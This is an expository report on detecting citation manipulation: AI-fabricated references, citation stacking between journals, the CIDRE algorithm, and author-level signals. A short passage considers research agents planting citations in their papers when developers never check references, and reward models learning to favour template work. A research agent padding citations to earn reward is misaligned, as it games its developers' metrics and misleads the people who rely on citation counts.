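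### False references as a by-product of AI

Language models sometimes invent references, and authors who do not check their citations can publish fake ones without meaning to deceive anyone. In a May 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues reported a search for fabricated references in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They checked the 77% of references that had an identifier from PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, and counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched no existing publication.

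CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gives the fabrication rate as 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports a lower rate of one affected paper in 277, or about 36 per 10,000. The two 2026 figures are compatible if the higher one counts fabricated references and the lower one counts papers with at least one of them.

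| Period | Fabrication rate per 10,000 papers | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 1 in 2,828 (3.5 per 10,000) |
| 2025 | 51.3 (end of year) | 1 in 458 (22 per 10,000) |
| Early 2026 | 56.9 | 1 in 277 (36 per 10,000) |

On this reading, an affected paper in early 2026 had 1.6 fabricated references on average. The team checked about 39 references per paper, so 57 fabrications per 10,000 papers would be roughly 1.5 per 10,000 references. The growth is alarming for anyone who relies on references to check a claim, but fabricated references still have a tiny effect on citation counts.

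A fabricated reference normally credits nobody, but indexing software can count it as a citation for the author it names. Ibrahim and colleagues planted references to nonexistent papers, and Google Scholar listed those papers and credited the citations to their invented author. Topaz's team found a 2025 paper in which 18 of the 30 references they checked were fabrications attributed to real urologists. If an index treated these the same way, the urologists would gain citations for papers they never wrote.

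A false reference can also resemble a real work. Nature (2026) describes one with a title similar to that of a preprint by Guillaume Cabanac, one of the researchers who investigated sneaked references. The reference named the wrong journal, and its identifier did not lead to the preprint. A database that matches titles loosely might still count it as a citation to Cabanac's work.

The number of fabricated references rose most sharply in mid-2024, as AI writing tools were spreading. The timing suggests that careless use of AI is an important cause, but the team also found patterns consistent with paper mills, so the total probably includes both accidents and fraud. The head of publication ethics at PLOS told Retraction Watch that the publisher does not automatically treat fabricated references as misconduct, because misconduct involves intent.

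Language models invent authors as well. *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) describes how researchers from Samsung and the University of Warsaw searched for names that models produce repeatedly, such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. On Zenodo, a public repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, they found 1,655 records under such names that were attributed to nonexistent journals and had false publication dates. The false dates suggest deliberate deception, but the names are probably a by-product of using a model, since a careful forger would avoid names that so many fakes share.

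### Citations that nobody sought

Real papers can also receive many citations that nobody planned. In May 2026, The Verge reported on a 2017 methods paper that had gained a surge of unsolicited citations from formulaic studies written with the help of AI. Methods papers are likely to be cited this way because studies that follow one template will probably all cite the same source for their method.

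Each of these citations may be proper. A study that uses a method should cite it, and its author would presumably do so even if nobody counted references. The total goes up because people are producing more studies of little value. It can therefore rise a lot without the method becoming more useful to science, which makes it a worse measure even though nobody is gaming it.

An auditor who looks only for culprits will miss this kind of inflation, or will wrongly blame the people who wrote the methods paper because its citation record now looks odd. Like padded citations, the inflation can also enter a reward model's training data, and the model may then learn to favour work that suits templates.

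Research agents could produce the same effect even if citations played no part in their reward. Suppose 500 agents built on one model write ten papers each, and the model habitually cites the same paper for a routine statistical test. That paper gains 5,000 citations. If a second pipeline selects agents or ideas by citation counts, it will reward whoever wrote that paper, even though nobody tried to manipulate citations.

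### What a citation costs to make

Until recently, human labour limited how many papers anyone could write for the sake of their references. Let *k* be the cost of producing a paper and getting it into an index, *r* the number of references in it that earn something, and *b* what each of them earns. Let *q* be the chance that somebody detects the scheme, and *L* the loss that would follow. Producing the paper pays if

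*r* × *b* > *k* + *q* × *L*.

Suppose a person needs 100 hours to write a passable paper, values their time at $20 an hour, and sells 20 of the paper's references. Each citation costs $100 to make. If a language model can produce the paper for $5, each citation costs 25 cents. These prices are illustrative, but a drop this large would make it worthwhile to plant citations that earn very little.

Papers that cite each other yield even more citations for the effort. If each of *n* papers cites all the others, they produce *n* × (*n* − 1) citations. Twenty papers produce 380 and 200 produce 39,800, so ten times as many papers yield about a hundred times as many citations. Ibrahim and colleagues had ChatGPT write 20 articles in the name of a scientist they had invented, which produced the same 380 citations and an h-index of 19. Google Scholar then ranked the invented scientist 36th among the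 most cited scientists working on fake news.

When *k* is close to zero, the main deterrent is the expected loss from detection, *q* × *L*. A scientist who is caught may lose a career, but someone using an account under an invented name can abandon it and open another. For a research agent, *L* depends on its developers. It is zero if they never check references and may be large if they withhold the reward for any paper with planted citations.

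Databases that admit only vetted journals raise *k*, because a seller has to get each paper accepted. This helps explain why so few of the suspicious citations on Google Scholar also appeared in Scopus. But the flagged cancer papers had all passed review at high-impact journals, so vetting is far from a complete barrier. Vetting also depends on human labour. If AI multiplies submissions and reviewers have no more time, each paper will get less scrutiny, and planting citations in vetted journals will become cheaper too.

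## Finding unusual citation flows between journals

Every citation that raises a journal's JIF has a source, so manipulation leaves a trace in the record of which journals cite which. An auditor can search that record before reading any papers. The simplest way is to calculate what share of the citations a journal receives comes from each citing journal. If a share looks high, a null model can estimate how many citations would pass between the two journals without manipulation.

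### Starting with shares

Suppose a small journal, R, has 250 citations in its JIF numerator. It supplied 10 of them itself, and a much larger journal, D, supplied 208. D also cited one older paper in R, which makes 209 citations in total. An auditor would calculate three shares:

| Share | Calculation | Result for R |
|---|---|---|
| Self-citations in the JIF numerator | 10 ÷ 250 | 4% |
| Largest donor's share of the JIF numerator | 208 ÷ 250 | 83% |
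| Share of the donor's citations that fall in the JIF window | 208 ÷ 209 | 99.5% |

When Clarivate suppresses a journal for self-citation, it publishes the journal's self-citation share. For stacking, it publishes the donor's share of the recipient's JIF numerator and the share of the donor's citations to the recipient that fall in the JIF window. In the 2025 release, *Genetic Resources and Crop Evolution* supplied 31% of the numerator of the *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology*, and 83% of its citations to that journal fell in the window. In the other pair, the donor supplied only 17% of the numerator, and 87% of its citations to the recipient fell in the window. A 17% share multiplies a JIF by only 1.2, so a journal can lose its JIF even if most of its citations don't come from one donor.

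The window share helps distinguish stacking from ordinary interest, because people who value a journal usually cite some of its older papers too. It doesn't help with a journal founded two years ago, which has no older papers to cite.

For self-citation, Clarivate also compares the journal's rank in its subject category with and without the self-citations. The same share of self-citations can affect rank very differently. *Mechanics of Advanced Materials and Structures* had 52% self-citations, which shifted its rank by 13% in one category and 29% in another. An earlier list from Clarivate (2019) includes *Ophthalmic Epidemiology*, with 42% self-citations and a rank shift of 25%.

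A guest article published by the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) argues that this comparison is unlikely to hurt small fields unduly, because it measures the effect on a journal's rank within its category. But a small field may not have its own category, as is the case for martial arts, the subject of the journal *Archives of Budo*.

In 2022, Clarivate introduced another check for what it calls self-stacking, in which one or more items in a journal concentrate their references on the journal's own JIF window. An example would be an editorial full of references to the journal's recent papers. Clarivate (2022) warned six journals and said it would suppress the JIFs of journals that continued. An auditor can look for self-stacking by calculating how much of the JIF numerator comes from each citing item.

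Outsiders can't reproduce Clarivate's decisions exactly because the company keeps its precise thresholds secret to prevent gaming, as it explains in *A Refresher Course on JCR Journal Suppression Policies*. Mohasel Arjomandi used open citation records to see how journals in 85 self-citation suppressions, from the data years 2015 to 2023, ranked by self-citation share. Of these, 59 were in the top 5% of journals for their year, but only 9 were in the top 1%. Many other journals therefore kept their JIFs despite having higher self-citation shares in the open data than suppressed journals. Clarivate's rank comparison may explain some of this, and gaps in the open data explain some of the rest. A high share is a reason to look at a journal more closely, but it doesn't predict suppression very well.

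### Estimating the expected flow

Two journals on the same narrow subject will cite each other heavily, and a large journal will give many citations to almost every other journal in its field. In *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2021) proposed CIDRE (citation donors and recipients), an algorithm that allows for both. They applied it to 48,821 journals in Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of papers and their references. For each year, they counted the citations from every journal to every other journal's papers in the JIF window.

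CIDRE's null model is a degree-corrected stochastic block model. It sorts journals into blocks with similar citation patterns, which roughly correspond to research fields. "Degree-corrected" means that the model also allows for how many citations each journal gives and receives. The expected number of citations from D to R is

λ = (D's share of the citations its block gives) × (R's share of the citations its block receives) × (citations from D's block to R's block).

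Suppose journal D gives 3,650 citations, 1% of its block's total, and journal R receives 250, 0.1% of its block's total. If 200,000 citations pass from D's block to R's, the model's expected number of citations from D to R is 0.01 × 0.001 × 200,000 = 2. D actually gives R 208. The expected number is slightly too high because R's share of its block's citations includes the suspicious ones.

CIDRE treats the flow from D to R as excessive if it meets two conditions:

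1. More than half of D's citations to R's earlier papers are to papers in the JIF window.
2. The number of citations in the window is significantly larger than the null model predicts.

For the second condition, CIDRE assumes the count follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events. If the model's expected count is 2, the chance of 5 or more citations is about 5%, the chance of 10 or more is about 1 in 21,500, and the chance of 208 is negligible. When the expected count is below one, CIDRE uses one instead, so that a single stray citation cannot qualify as excessive.

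Each of these chances is a p-value, the probability of a flow at least that large under the null model. CIDRE calculates one for every pair of journals with a flow between them. If a network had a million honest pairs, a cut-off of 1% could produce up to 10,000 false alarms. CIDRE therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks all *M* pairs from the smallest p-value to the largest and accepts the first *m*, where *m* is the largest rank for which

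*p*(*m*) ≤ 0.01 × *m* ÷ *M*.

With a million pairs, the first 10,000 would all pass if the 10,000th p-value were at most 0.01 × 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0001. The correction is meant to keep false alarms to about 1% of the pairs that pass.

It can do so only if the null model describes honest citing well, and the Poisson assumption is doubtful because citations are not independent events. A survey article may give a journal a hundred citations at once, which the Poisson model treats as a hundred independent events.

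### From excessive flows to groups

If a flow meets both conditions, CIDRE counts all its citations in the window as excess citations, including the few that the model expected. Each journal then gets two scores:

donor score = excess citations given to other members of the group ÷ all citations given

recipient score = excess citations received from other members of the group ÷ all citations received

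CIDRE forms its groups in four steps:

1. It starts with every journal in one group and calculates the scores.
2. It removes any journal whose donor score and recipient score are both below 0.15.
3. It recalculates the scores without the removed journals, and repeats the removal until no more journals drop out.
4. It divides the remaining journals into groups connected by excessive flows, and keeps those with at least 50 citations between members.

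Kojaku and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.15 because every recipient suspended for stacking had received at least 15% of its citations from donors. A higher threshold would leave smaller and more tightly connected groups, and they suggest examining these first when there are too many groups to inspect.

### What CIDRE found in data up to 2019

CIDRE found 184 groups in the data for 2010 to 2019, with an average of four journals each. To test CIDRE, Kojaku and colleagues formed 22 groups by merging the journal pairs suspended for stacking. They counted one of these 22 groups as found if it contained at least two journals from a CIDRE group and at least half of that CIDRE group's journals.

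By this criterion, CIDRE found 12 of the 22 groups, 11 of them in or before the year of suspension. Three standard methods for finding communities in networks found none. Those methods look for journals that cite each other a lot, which journals in the same field normally do.

Gaps in the data explain some of the ten misses. In three groups, Microsoft Academic Graph recorded no citations from the donors to the other members. In another, the suspicious citations came from two papers that were later retracted and that the database did not index. CIDRE found that group once the researchers added the two papers to the data. Retracting a paper can therefore hide evidence about the journal that benefited from its citations.

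Clarivate had not suspended 159 of the groups CIDRE found. In 93 of these (58%), more than a fifth of the citations within the group came from a single paper or author. One would expect a test that treats citations arriving in bulk as separate events to flag such groups.

Some of the groups had ordinary explanations. One existed because the *Keats-Shelley Journal* published an annual bibliography, a 42-page article with 40 pages of references. Without its citations, the JIFs of seven literature journals would have fallen by at least 57%. In crystallography, two journals required authors who used a popular software program to cite the paper describing it, and articles in those journals cited that paper 594 times in 2017.

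The citations between two mathematical journals that had the same chief editor are harder to explain innocently. In 2019, 52 of the 150 papers in one journal cited recent papers in the other, and 84% of the authors who wrote those 52 papers had never cited the other journal before. No single paper or author accounted for the flow. CIDRE's scores alone would not distinguish this case from the bibliography, so somebody has to look at the papers and the editorial boards.

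Another group from the 2019 data attracted attention much later. It contained the *International Journal of Surgery* and two sister journals, which cited it 592 times. Of these citations, 483 went to one guideline on writing surgical case reports, which the sister journals required authors to cite. The guideline's author was an editor of both the *International Journal of Surgery* and one of the sister journals. Without the citations to the guideline, the *International Journal of Surgery*'s JIF would have been 20% lower. When the guideline became too old to count towards the JIF, an updated version replaced it.

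Retraction Watch's *Controversial editorial practices boost plastic surgeon’s publishing empire* (2026) reports that three such guidelines accounted for 3.4 points of the journal's JIF of 15.3 in 2022. A bibliometrician who helped with the analysis said guidelines often deserve citation, but requiring it regardless of relevance is a problem. The editor now publishes the guidelines in a journal at his new company, and the surgery journals have kept citing them. An auditor who tracked only citations to the original journal would see the problem fade as the citations moved to the new one.

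A week after the investigation, Clarivate stopped indexing new content from six of the surgery journals while it re-evaluated them, according to Retraction Watch. Clarivate cited concerns about the quality of their content but gave no details, so its decision does not confirm CIDRE's flag. The citation requirement explains the flow that CIDRE found, and it had a large effect on the JIF.

### Why CIDRE missed 15 stacking pairs

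Mohasel Arjomandi ran CIDRE on open citation records covering 85,437 journals and got much worse results. The records contained both journals for 15 of the stacking pairs that Clarivate had named in the data years 2018 to 2023, and CIDRE found none of those 15.

Missing references were responsible for some of the failures, but two pairs from the 2023 data were well covered:

| Donor | Recipient | Donor's citations in the JIF window | Recipient score | Donor score |
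|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Optik* | *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics* | 99.5% | 0.83 | 0.057 |
| *Environmental Science and Pollution Research* | *Climate Change Economics* | 85.5% | 0.32 | 0.035 |

Both flows passed CIDRE's test for excess citations, and both recipients scored well above 0.15. The trouble was the size of the donors. Journals D and R, whose invented counts match the scores of the first pair, show how the group disappears:

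1. R's recipient score is 208 ÷ 250 = 0.83, so CIDRE keeps R for the moment.
2. D's donor score is 208 ÷ 3,650 = 0.057. Its recipient score is also below 0.15, so CIDRE removes D.
3. Without D, R receives no excess citations from the journals that remain. Its recipient score falls to 0, and CIDRE removes R as well.

D would have stayed if it had given no more than 1,386 citations in total, since 208 ÷ 1,386 is just over 0.15. A donor of D's actual size could give R up to 547 excess citations and still drop out. The 0.15 threshold was chosen because suspended recipients had received at least that share of their citations from donors, but that share doesn't measure how much of a donor's output goes to the recipient.

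CIDRE still found none of the 15 pairs when Mohasel Arjomandi tried four lower thresholds for donors and left the threshold for recipients unchanged. Large journals have excessive flows to many others, so keeping them joins separate groups. The largest group grew from 28 journals at the original setting to 163 at a donor threshold of 0.05 and 3,056 at 0.01. At 0.05, *Optik* and the *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics* both remained, but in a group of 13 journals. The pair made up only 15% of that group, and a match required half.

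CIDRE can still find stacking between small journals. On the open data, it produced a group for 2015 containing only *Applied Clinical Informatics* and *Methods of Information in Medicine*, and one for 2017 containing only *Liver Cancer* and *Digestive Diseases*. All four journals lost their JIFs for stacking in those data years. However, an auditor should not rely on CIDRE to find a large journal feeding citations to a small one.

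### Scoring the recipient alone

A recipient's JIF rises by the same amount whether its 208 citations come from a large journal or a small one. Mohasel Arjomandi therefore dropped the donor score and the groups, and kept CIDRE's test for excessive flows. The new rule flags a journal in any year when it receives at least 50 excess citations from other journals and these make up at least 15% of all the citations it receives. R meets both conditions, with 208 excess citations that make up 83% of its total.

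Between 2015 and 2023, the rule flagged 10 of 28 journals that Clarivate had listed for stacking, or 36%. It flagged 3.4% of all journals that had at least 20 citations in their JIF numerator in some year. The ratio of the two percentages, called the enrichment, is 10.5. These figures exclude two listed journals whose cases inspired the rule, because including them would have overstated its performance.

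Part of the enrichment comes from size. A journal with few citations can't have 50 excess ones, so the rule flagged none of the smallest 30% of journals, and most of the journals listed for stacking were larger than these. Mohasel Arjomandi compared each listed journal with ten unlisted journals of similar size. The rule flagged 7.1% of the unlisted journals, which lowered the enrichment to 5.0 (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.9). Journals listed for stacking were still much more likely to be flagged than other journals of their size.

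The flags also depend on how the null model divides journals into blocks. Fitting the model involves a random search, and six fits of the same network produced between 2,131 and 2,912 blocks. For a typical pair of fits, only 62% of the journals flagged under either fit were flagged under both. Mohasel Arjomandi therefore also applied a stricter rule, counting only flags that appeared in all seven available fits. This rule flagged 2.3% of journals and still caught 9 of the 28 listed ones. Its enrichment was 13.9 before matching for size and 6.9 afterwards. The rule was chosen after the results were known, so its advantage may be smaller on new data.

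Even with a fivefold enrichment, the rule flagged about 1,000 journals, or 3.4% of the 29,611 in the population, which is a long list for an auditor to check. Clarivate had listed only about 1% of the flagged journals for stacking. Some of the others may have manipulated their JIFs without meeting Clarivate's thresholds, but the enrichment can't show how many. The rule also missed 18 of the 28 journals Clarivate listed, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a journal has not manipulated its JIF.

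### Inside the flagged flows

Mohasel Arjomandi matched a random sample of 196 flagged pairs with pairs that had similar numbers of citations but whose recipients had never been flagged, then checked both groups for three signs of a problem: a journal on Clarivate's lists, a publisher shared by donor and recipient, or a flow in which a tenth of the citing papers supplied at least half of the citations. At least one sign was present in 28.1% of the flagged pairs and 6.1% of the others.

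Mohasel Arjomandi calls the 28.1% a lower bound on the share of flags that are correct. That seems too generous if a correct flag is one that catches manipulation, because by far the most common sign was a shared publisher (19.4% of flagged pairs), which is often innocent. Only 5.1% of flagged pairs had a donor on Clarivate's lists, though none of the comparison pairs did.

The citing papers provide better clues. In flagged pairs, each citing paper typically cited the recipient journal 1.98 times, compared with 1.28 times in other pairs. The titles of the citing and cited papers also had less vocabulary in common, whereas they should have had more if a shared subject explained the citations. This difference remained among pairs from different blocks, so it did not arise simply because the null model had flagged journals from distant fields.

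In the flagged flows, the top tenth of citing papers supplied no larger a share of the citations than in the comparison pairs. Most of these flows therefore seem to come from many papers that each cite the recipient journal slightly too often, unlike the famous stacking cases, in which one review could supply hundreds of citations. Checking only for papers with suspiciously long reference lists would miss most of the flagged flows.

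Barnes and colleagues also reported in 2026 that journals flagged in Clarivate's data receive citations from closer parts of the journal network, as Mohasel Arjomandi notes. This need not contradict the finding about titles, because two journals that cite each other heavily may be close in a citation network even if their papers have little in common.

### Comparison with plain rules

Fitting a null model takes work, so it should detect cases that a simple share would miss. Mohasel Arjomandi compared the recipient rule with two simple rules based on the largest donor's share, and with a version of the recipient rule whose null model ignored research fields by putting all journals in one block.

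| Rule | All journals flagged | Listed journals flagged, of 28 | Enrichment | Enrichment after matching for size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient rule, one fit | 3.4% | 10 | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Recipient rule, all seven fits | 2.3% | 9 | 13.9 | 6.9 |
| Recipient rule, no research fields | 11.6% | 14 | 4.3 | – |
| Largest donor supplies at least 43% | 3.4% | 3 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| Largest donor supplies at least 15% and 50 citations | 3.0% | 7 | 8.4 | 5.0 |

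When the rule did not account for research fields, it caught four more listed journals but flagged more than three times as many journals overall.

Although its threshold was set to flag as many journals as the recipient rule, the 43% rule did badly because small journals can reach a high share by accident. If a journal has only 20 citations in its numerator, 9 from one donor are enough. The rule flagged 6% of the smallest tenth of journals and 0.2% of the largest tenth. Its enrichment after matching for size looks respectable, but it is based on only three listed journals and has a confidence interval from 0 to 30.

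Requiring at least 50 citations fixes most of this. The second plain rule caught 7 listed journals and the recipient rule caught 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An auditor with limited time could reasonably start with this plain rule, since it needs only a table of citation counts.

Using both rules would be better still. Both rules flagged six of the 28 listed journals, the recipient rule alone flagged four more, and the plain rule alone flagged one more, for a total of 11. The overlap was much smaller across all journals, where only 22% of those flagged by either rule were flagged by both. The combined list would therefore contain roughly 5% of all journals.

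### Flags before Clarivate's listing

The recipient rule flagged eight journals before Clarivate first listed them. It flagged *Granular Computing* every year from 2016 to 2020, three to seven years before the journal's listing in the 2023 data. In four of those years, the journal's largest source of excess citations was *Information Sciences*, which Clarivate later named as its donor. The rule also flagged *Panminerva Medica* and *Minerva Medica* three to four years before their listing, and the *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics* one year before.

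Looking back only at the journals that Clarivate listed makes the rule seem better at prediction than it is, because that approach leaves out the hundreds of flagged journals that Clarivate never listed. For a fairer test, Mohasel Arjomandi fixed the flags from 2015 to 2023 before opening Clarivate's lists for the data years 2024 and 2025. These flags came from the stricter rule, which required all seven fits to agree.

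Those lists contained eight journals newly listed for stacking, six of which were in the population. One of the six had a flag: the *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology*, which the rule had flagged in 2022 and Clarivate listed for 2024. One in six is 7.4 times the rate among the other journals. But if flags had no predictive value, and each journal had a 2.3% chance of having one, the chance of at least one hit would be

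1 − (1 − 0.023)⁶ = 13%.

The test is therefore inconclusive. The citation data also ended in 2023, so the rule could not have caught a scheme that began in 2024.

### Missing and misplaced references

All these methods require data on which papers each journal cites, and open databases have incomplete records. Many publishers deposit their reference lists with Crossref, but some do not. Mohasel Arjomandi's self-citation shares came within ten percentage points of Clarivate's for 36 of the 50 journals whose lists were available. The calculated share was zero for the seven journals whose lists were missing, and in every case this differed from Clarivate's figure by more than ten points.

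Missing references can make a manipulated journal look normal. Suppose a journal has 100 citations in its numerator, 60 of them from itself. If its publisher deposits no references, the open data will contain only the 40 citations from elsewhere, and the self-citation share will fall from 60% to zero. Similarly, when a stacking donor's references are missing, the recipient appears to have fewer citations, and there is no record of where the rest came from. Several of the donors that Clarivate has named can't be detected in the open data for this reason.

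Gaps in citation data can also make an honest journal look suspicious. If 30 of the 100 citations a journal receives come from its own articles, and half of the other 70 are missing from the data, its self-citation share will appear to be 46% (30 ÷ 65) instead of 30%. This is more likely for a journal whose usual readers publish in venues where citations are poorly recorded.

*Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata* (2026) found that OpenAlex, a large open database, is missing more references for articles from less prestigious institutions, lower-impact journals and poorer countries. Among articles from the Global South that were below the median for both prestige and journal impact, 57% had no references listed there. An auditor who applies one threshold to every journal could therefore make more mistakes about journals in poorer countries.

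Open data can also contain references that do not belong in the calculation. For example, counting citations from biodiversity download records would have pushed *Zootaxa*'s score above 600. These records would have supplied 14.4% of all JIF-window citations in 2020, heavily concentrated in a few taxonomy journals. Mohasel Arjomandi excluded them by requiring every citing item to belong to a journal.

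An auditor who knows about the downloads can easily apply that filter, and a score above 600 is hard to overlook. Missing references are more dangerous because the result can look normal. Before clearing a journal, an auditor should check how many of its papers have reference lists in the data, and do the same for the journals most likely to be its donors.

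## Finding manipulation by authors and in single papers

Methods for detecting manipulation by journals add up citations from many papers, so they would miss an author who gained fifty citations from five papers in five different journals. To find such cases, an auditor has to look at who cites each author, how often, and what the citing papers contain. Most signals of this manipulation are easy to calculate, but honest work can produce any of them.

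### Self-citation within a field

The most obvious signal is the share of an author's citations that come from their own papers. *A standardized citation metrics author database annotated for scientific field* (Ioannidis, Baas and colleagues, 2019) reports this share for 100,000 of the most-cited scientists in Scopus. It counts a citation as a self-citation if the two papers have any author in common. The median career share was 12.7%, and half of the scientists had shares between 8.6% and 17.7%. Self-citations made up more than 40% for 1,085 scientists, and the highest share was 93.8%.

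The database assigns each scientist to one of 176 subfields, so an auditor can compare people who do similar work. Even a subfield may be too broad, since someone in a speciality with only three active groups has to cite their own group often. For this reason, *Trends in self-citation rates in high-impact neurology, neuroscience, and psychiatry journals* argues against a single cut-off. Ioannidis and colleagues recommend examining extreme cases one by one. They also warn that subtracting self-citations may not be enough, because extreme rates may accompany other problems.

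### Many citations from few sources

An author who trades or buys citations can keep self-citation low, but the citations may still come from very few people. *Metrics to Detect Small-Scale and Large-Scale Citation Orchestration* (Evdaimon, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2024) counts how many citing authors it takes to account for half of a scientist's citations. Outside physics and astronomy, the median was 36, and the lowest 1% of scientists had fewer than five.

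They left out physics and astronomy because 73% of the scientists with the lowest values worked in that field. Most of these were particle physicists, who work in huge collaborations that put every member's name on every paper. The measure mainly finds particle physicists unless scientists are compared within their own fields.

Their other measure is meant to detect citations aimed at raising the h-index. An author with an h-index of *h* must have at least *h*² citations in total. The median ratio of total citations to *h*² is 4.11, and the lowest 1% of authors have a ratio of about 2.45 or below. For an author with an h-index of 30, those ratios correspond to roughly 3,700 and 2,200 citations. Directing citations to papers just below the h-index threshold would be expected to produce a low ratio. But an author with many solid papers and no famous one will also have a low ratio, and Evdaimon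 and colleagues say that no absolute cut-off can identify deliberate manipulation.

Ibrahim and colleagues, who bought citations for an invented scientist, proposed the c²-index, the largest number *n* such that *n* papers each cite a scientist at least *n* times. Because pioneers in a field may also have a high c²-index, the researchers multiply it by the share of the scientist's citations that come from those papers. If 40 papers each cite someone at least 40 times and together supply 10% of that person's citations, the adjusted index is 40 × 0.10 = 4.

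No Nobel laureate in their data had an adjusted index above 2, while four scientists involved in public citation or publishing scandals all scored above 5. Four cases are too few to show how often the index would be wrong. The index would also miss small purchases of citations. Fifty citations from five papers cannot produce a c²-index above 5, and if they make up 5% of the buyer's citations, the adjusted index is at most 0.25.

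### Reference lists that favour one author

*Detecting anomalous referencing patterns in PubMed papers* (Wren and Georgescu, 2022) presents a method for measuring how unusual such concentrations are. Wren and Georgescu studied 20,803 authors with at least 100 papers each, and excluded self-citations. For each author, they counted how many references each citing paper made to that author's work.

Most papers that cite an outside author contain one reference to that author, fewer contain two, and fewer still contain three. Plotted against the number of references on logarithmic scales, the number of papers falls roughly along a straight line, a pattern known as Zipf's law, so we can estimate from the low reference counts how rare the high ones should be. About 1% of citing papers contain more than five references to the same outside author, and one in 3,942 contains 17 or more.

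Wren and Georgescu summarise each author's pattern with the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If *n* papers cite the author, and paper *i* does so *x*(*i*) times, then

*G* = Σ |*x*(*i*) − *x*(*j*)| ÷ (2 × *n*² × mean of *x*),

where the sum covers every *i* and every *j*. Suppose ten papers cite an author twice each. All the differences are zero, so *G* is 0. If nine papers cite the author once and the tenth does so 11 times, the total is still 20, but *G* is 180 ÷ (2 × 100 × 2) = 0.45.

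To estimate what the Gini values would look like without manipulation, Wren and Georgescu assumed that authors rarely ask anyone to remove citations to their work, so manipulation should raise the values but not lower them. They fitted a normal curve to the lower half of the distribution and used it as the null model. At a false discovery rate of 5%, 81 authors (0.4%) had values too high to fit the curve, and at 10%, 231 (1.1%) did. From the excess over the whole distribution, they estimated that about 16% of the authors may have manipulated reference lists at least once.

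The 16% estimate is fragile because it attributes the whole excess to manipulation. Values for honest authors might also be lopsided, for instance if some fields tend to cite several papers by one person together. The smaller figures depend on the same curve, but they concern authors much further from it. Even so, a 5% false discovery rate limits how many authors are wrongly called unusual, but doesn't measure how many of the unusual ones are honest.

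Long reviews can produce high values without manipulation. When Wren and Georgescu excluded papers with more than 150 references, one author in the top 1% fell by 788 places, but the others fell by only one on average. They also looked for other signs of manipulation, such as long runs of consecutive references to the author and citing papers concentrated in one journal. Authors who cited themselves in at least 18% of their own references were more likely to receive distorted citations from others.

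### Comparing suspicious profiles with matched authors

Ibrahim and colleagues compared the five authors with suspicious Google Scholar profiles to authors with similar fields, career lengths, and numbers of papers and citations. The matched authors' citations rose gradually to a peak, while the suspicious authors' citations jumped in a single year. Scopus was missing 96% of the suspicious authors' peak-year citations, compared with 43% for the matched authors.

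They then examined the ten papers that cited each author most. Matched authors received at most 15 references from any one of these papers. One suspicious author received 45 references from each citing paper, always to the same 45 works.

The researchers picked the five profiles because they looked irregular, so the comparison can't show how often an honest profile would look equally odd. A sudden peak can follow a real breakthrough, or a surge of formulaic studies that all use the same method. Scopus doesn't cover every venue, so an honest author whose readers publish elsewhere could lose far more than 43%. The repeated list of 45 works is much harder to explain innocently than the peak or the fall.

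### References missing from the text

Some planted references are never mentioned in the paper's main text. Ibrahim and colleagues examined 50 papers for the suspicious authors, and in 18 of them the main text mentioned none of the suspicious author's works. One two-page paper cited a single reference in its text but listed 29 works by the suspicious author. Careless editing can leave a few unused references behind, but it is unlikely to explain so many by one person.

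Sneaked references do not appear even in the paper's reference list, so finding them requires comparing the paper with its metadata. Besançon and colleagues tested three methods on the journal where they had found about 80,000 of them:

1. Compare the number of references in the PDF with the number registered at Crossref.
2. Find the last reference in the PDF, locate it in the registered list, and treat everything after it as sneaked.
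3. Search the full text of the PDF for each registered reference, and treat it as sneaked if no passage resembles it closely.

Comparing lengths overestimated the total by 7%, and for one paper it was wrong by 465 references. The software that reads PDFs often skips references, which makes papers without sneaked references seem to have some. The other two methods agreed on 2,953 of 3,186 papers, and their totals differed by less than 1%. However, the second method needed adjustments that relied on every sneaked reference in this journal citing the journal itself, so it may not work as well elsewhere. The third should be more widely useful, but it fails if the publisher registers only an identifier for each reference or if a page header interrupts the text.

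The researchers also tried comparing the lengths of reference lists for 47 million papers. About 4.2 million had noticeably fewer references in the PDF than at Crossref, far too many to check by hand. Individual references were hard to match because many in the PDFs had no identifiers, and some that seemed to be missing were in supplementary files. The method is practical for checking a suspicious journal or a pipeline's own output, but not yet for finding sneaked references across all of science.

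### Readership and topical fit

People normally open a paper before citing it, so a paper with many citations and few readers is suspicious. The flagged cancer papers fitted this pattern. This check depends on accurate readership data, but people may read copies on other websites, and anyone can inflate a download count with a simple program.

The subject of a reference can also make it look out of place. Most of the citations that Ibrahim and colleagues bought came from papers about fake news in a journal that mainly publishes chemistry. But a biologist may have a good reason to cite an economist's statistical method, so an auditor has to read the sentence around the reference. Wren and Georgescu did this for one highly ranked author and found trivial remarks followed by long blocks of references to his papers.

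### What graph-learning detectors add

Erdoğan and colleagues describe two graph-learning detectors, which learn which papers tend to cite each other and look for citations that do not fit the pattern. Avros and colleagues removed citations from a network at random, tested whether a model could restore them, and flagged those it could not reliably restore. Liu and colleagues built GLAD, which also uses the text around citations and so could detect poor topical fit in far more papers than a person could read.

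GLAD outperformed simpler methods on simulated anomalies. That doesn't show how well it would find purchased citations, because a seller can choose papers on plausible subjects. Flagging links that are hard to predict may also penalise unusual but valuable connections between fields. It could also miss a citation ring, because members cite each other so regularly that their links are easy to predict.

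Other methods use the relationships between authors. *Identifying Anomalous Citations for Objective Evaluation of Scholarly Article Impact* (Bai, Xia and colleagues, 2016) reduced the weight of citations between people with a possible conflict of interest, based partly on how often and for how long they had collaborated. This avoids accusing anyone, but it also discounts honest citations between close colleagues.

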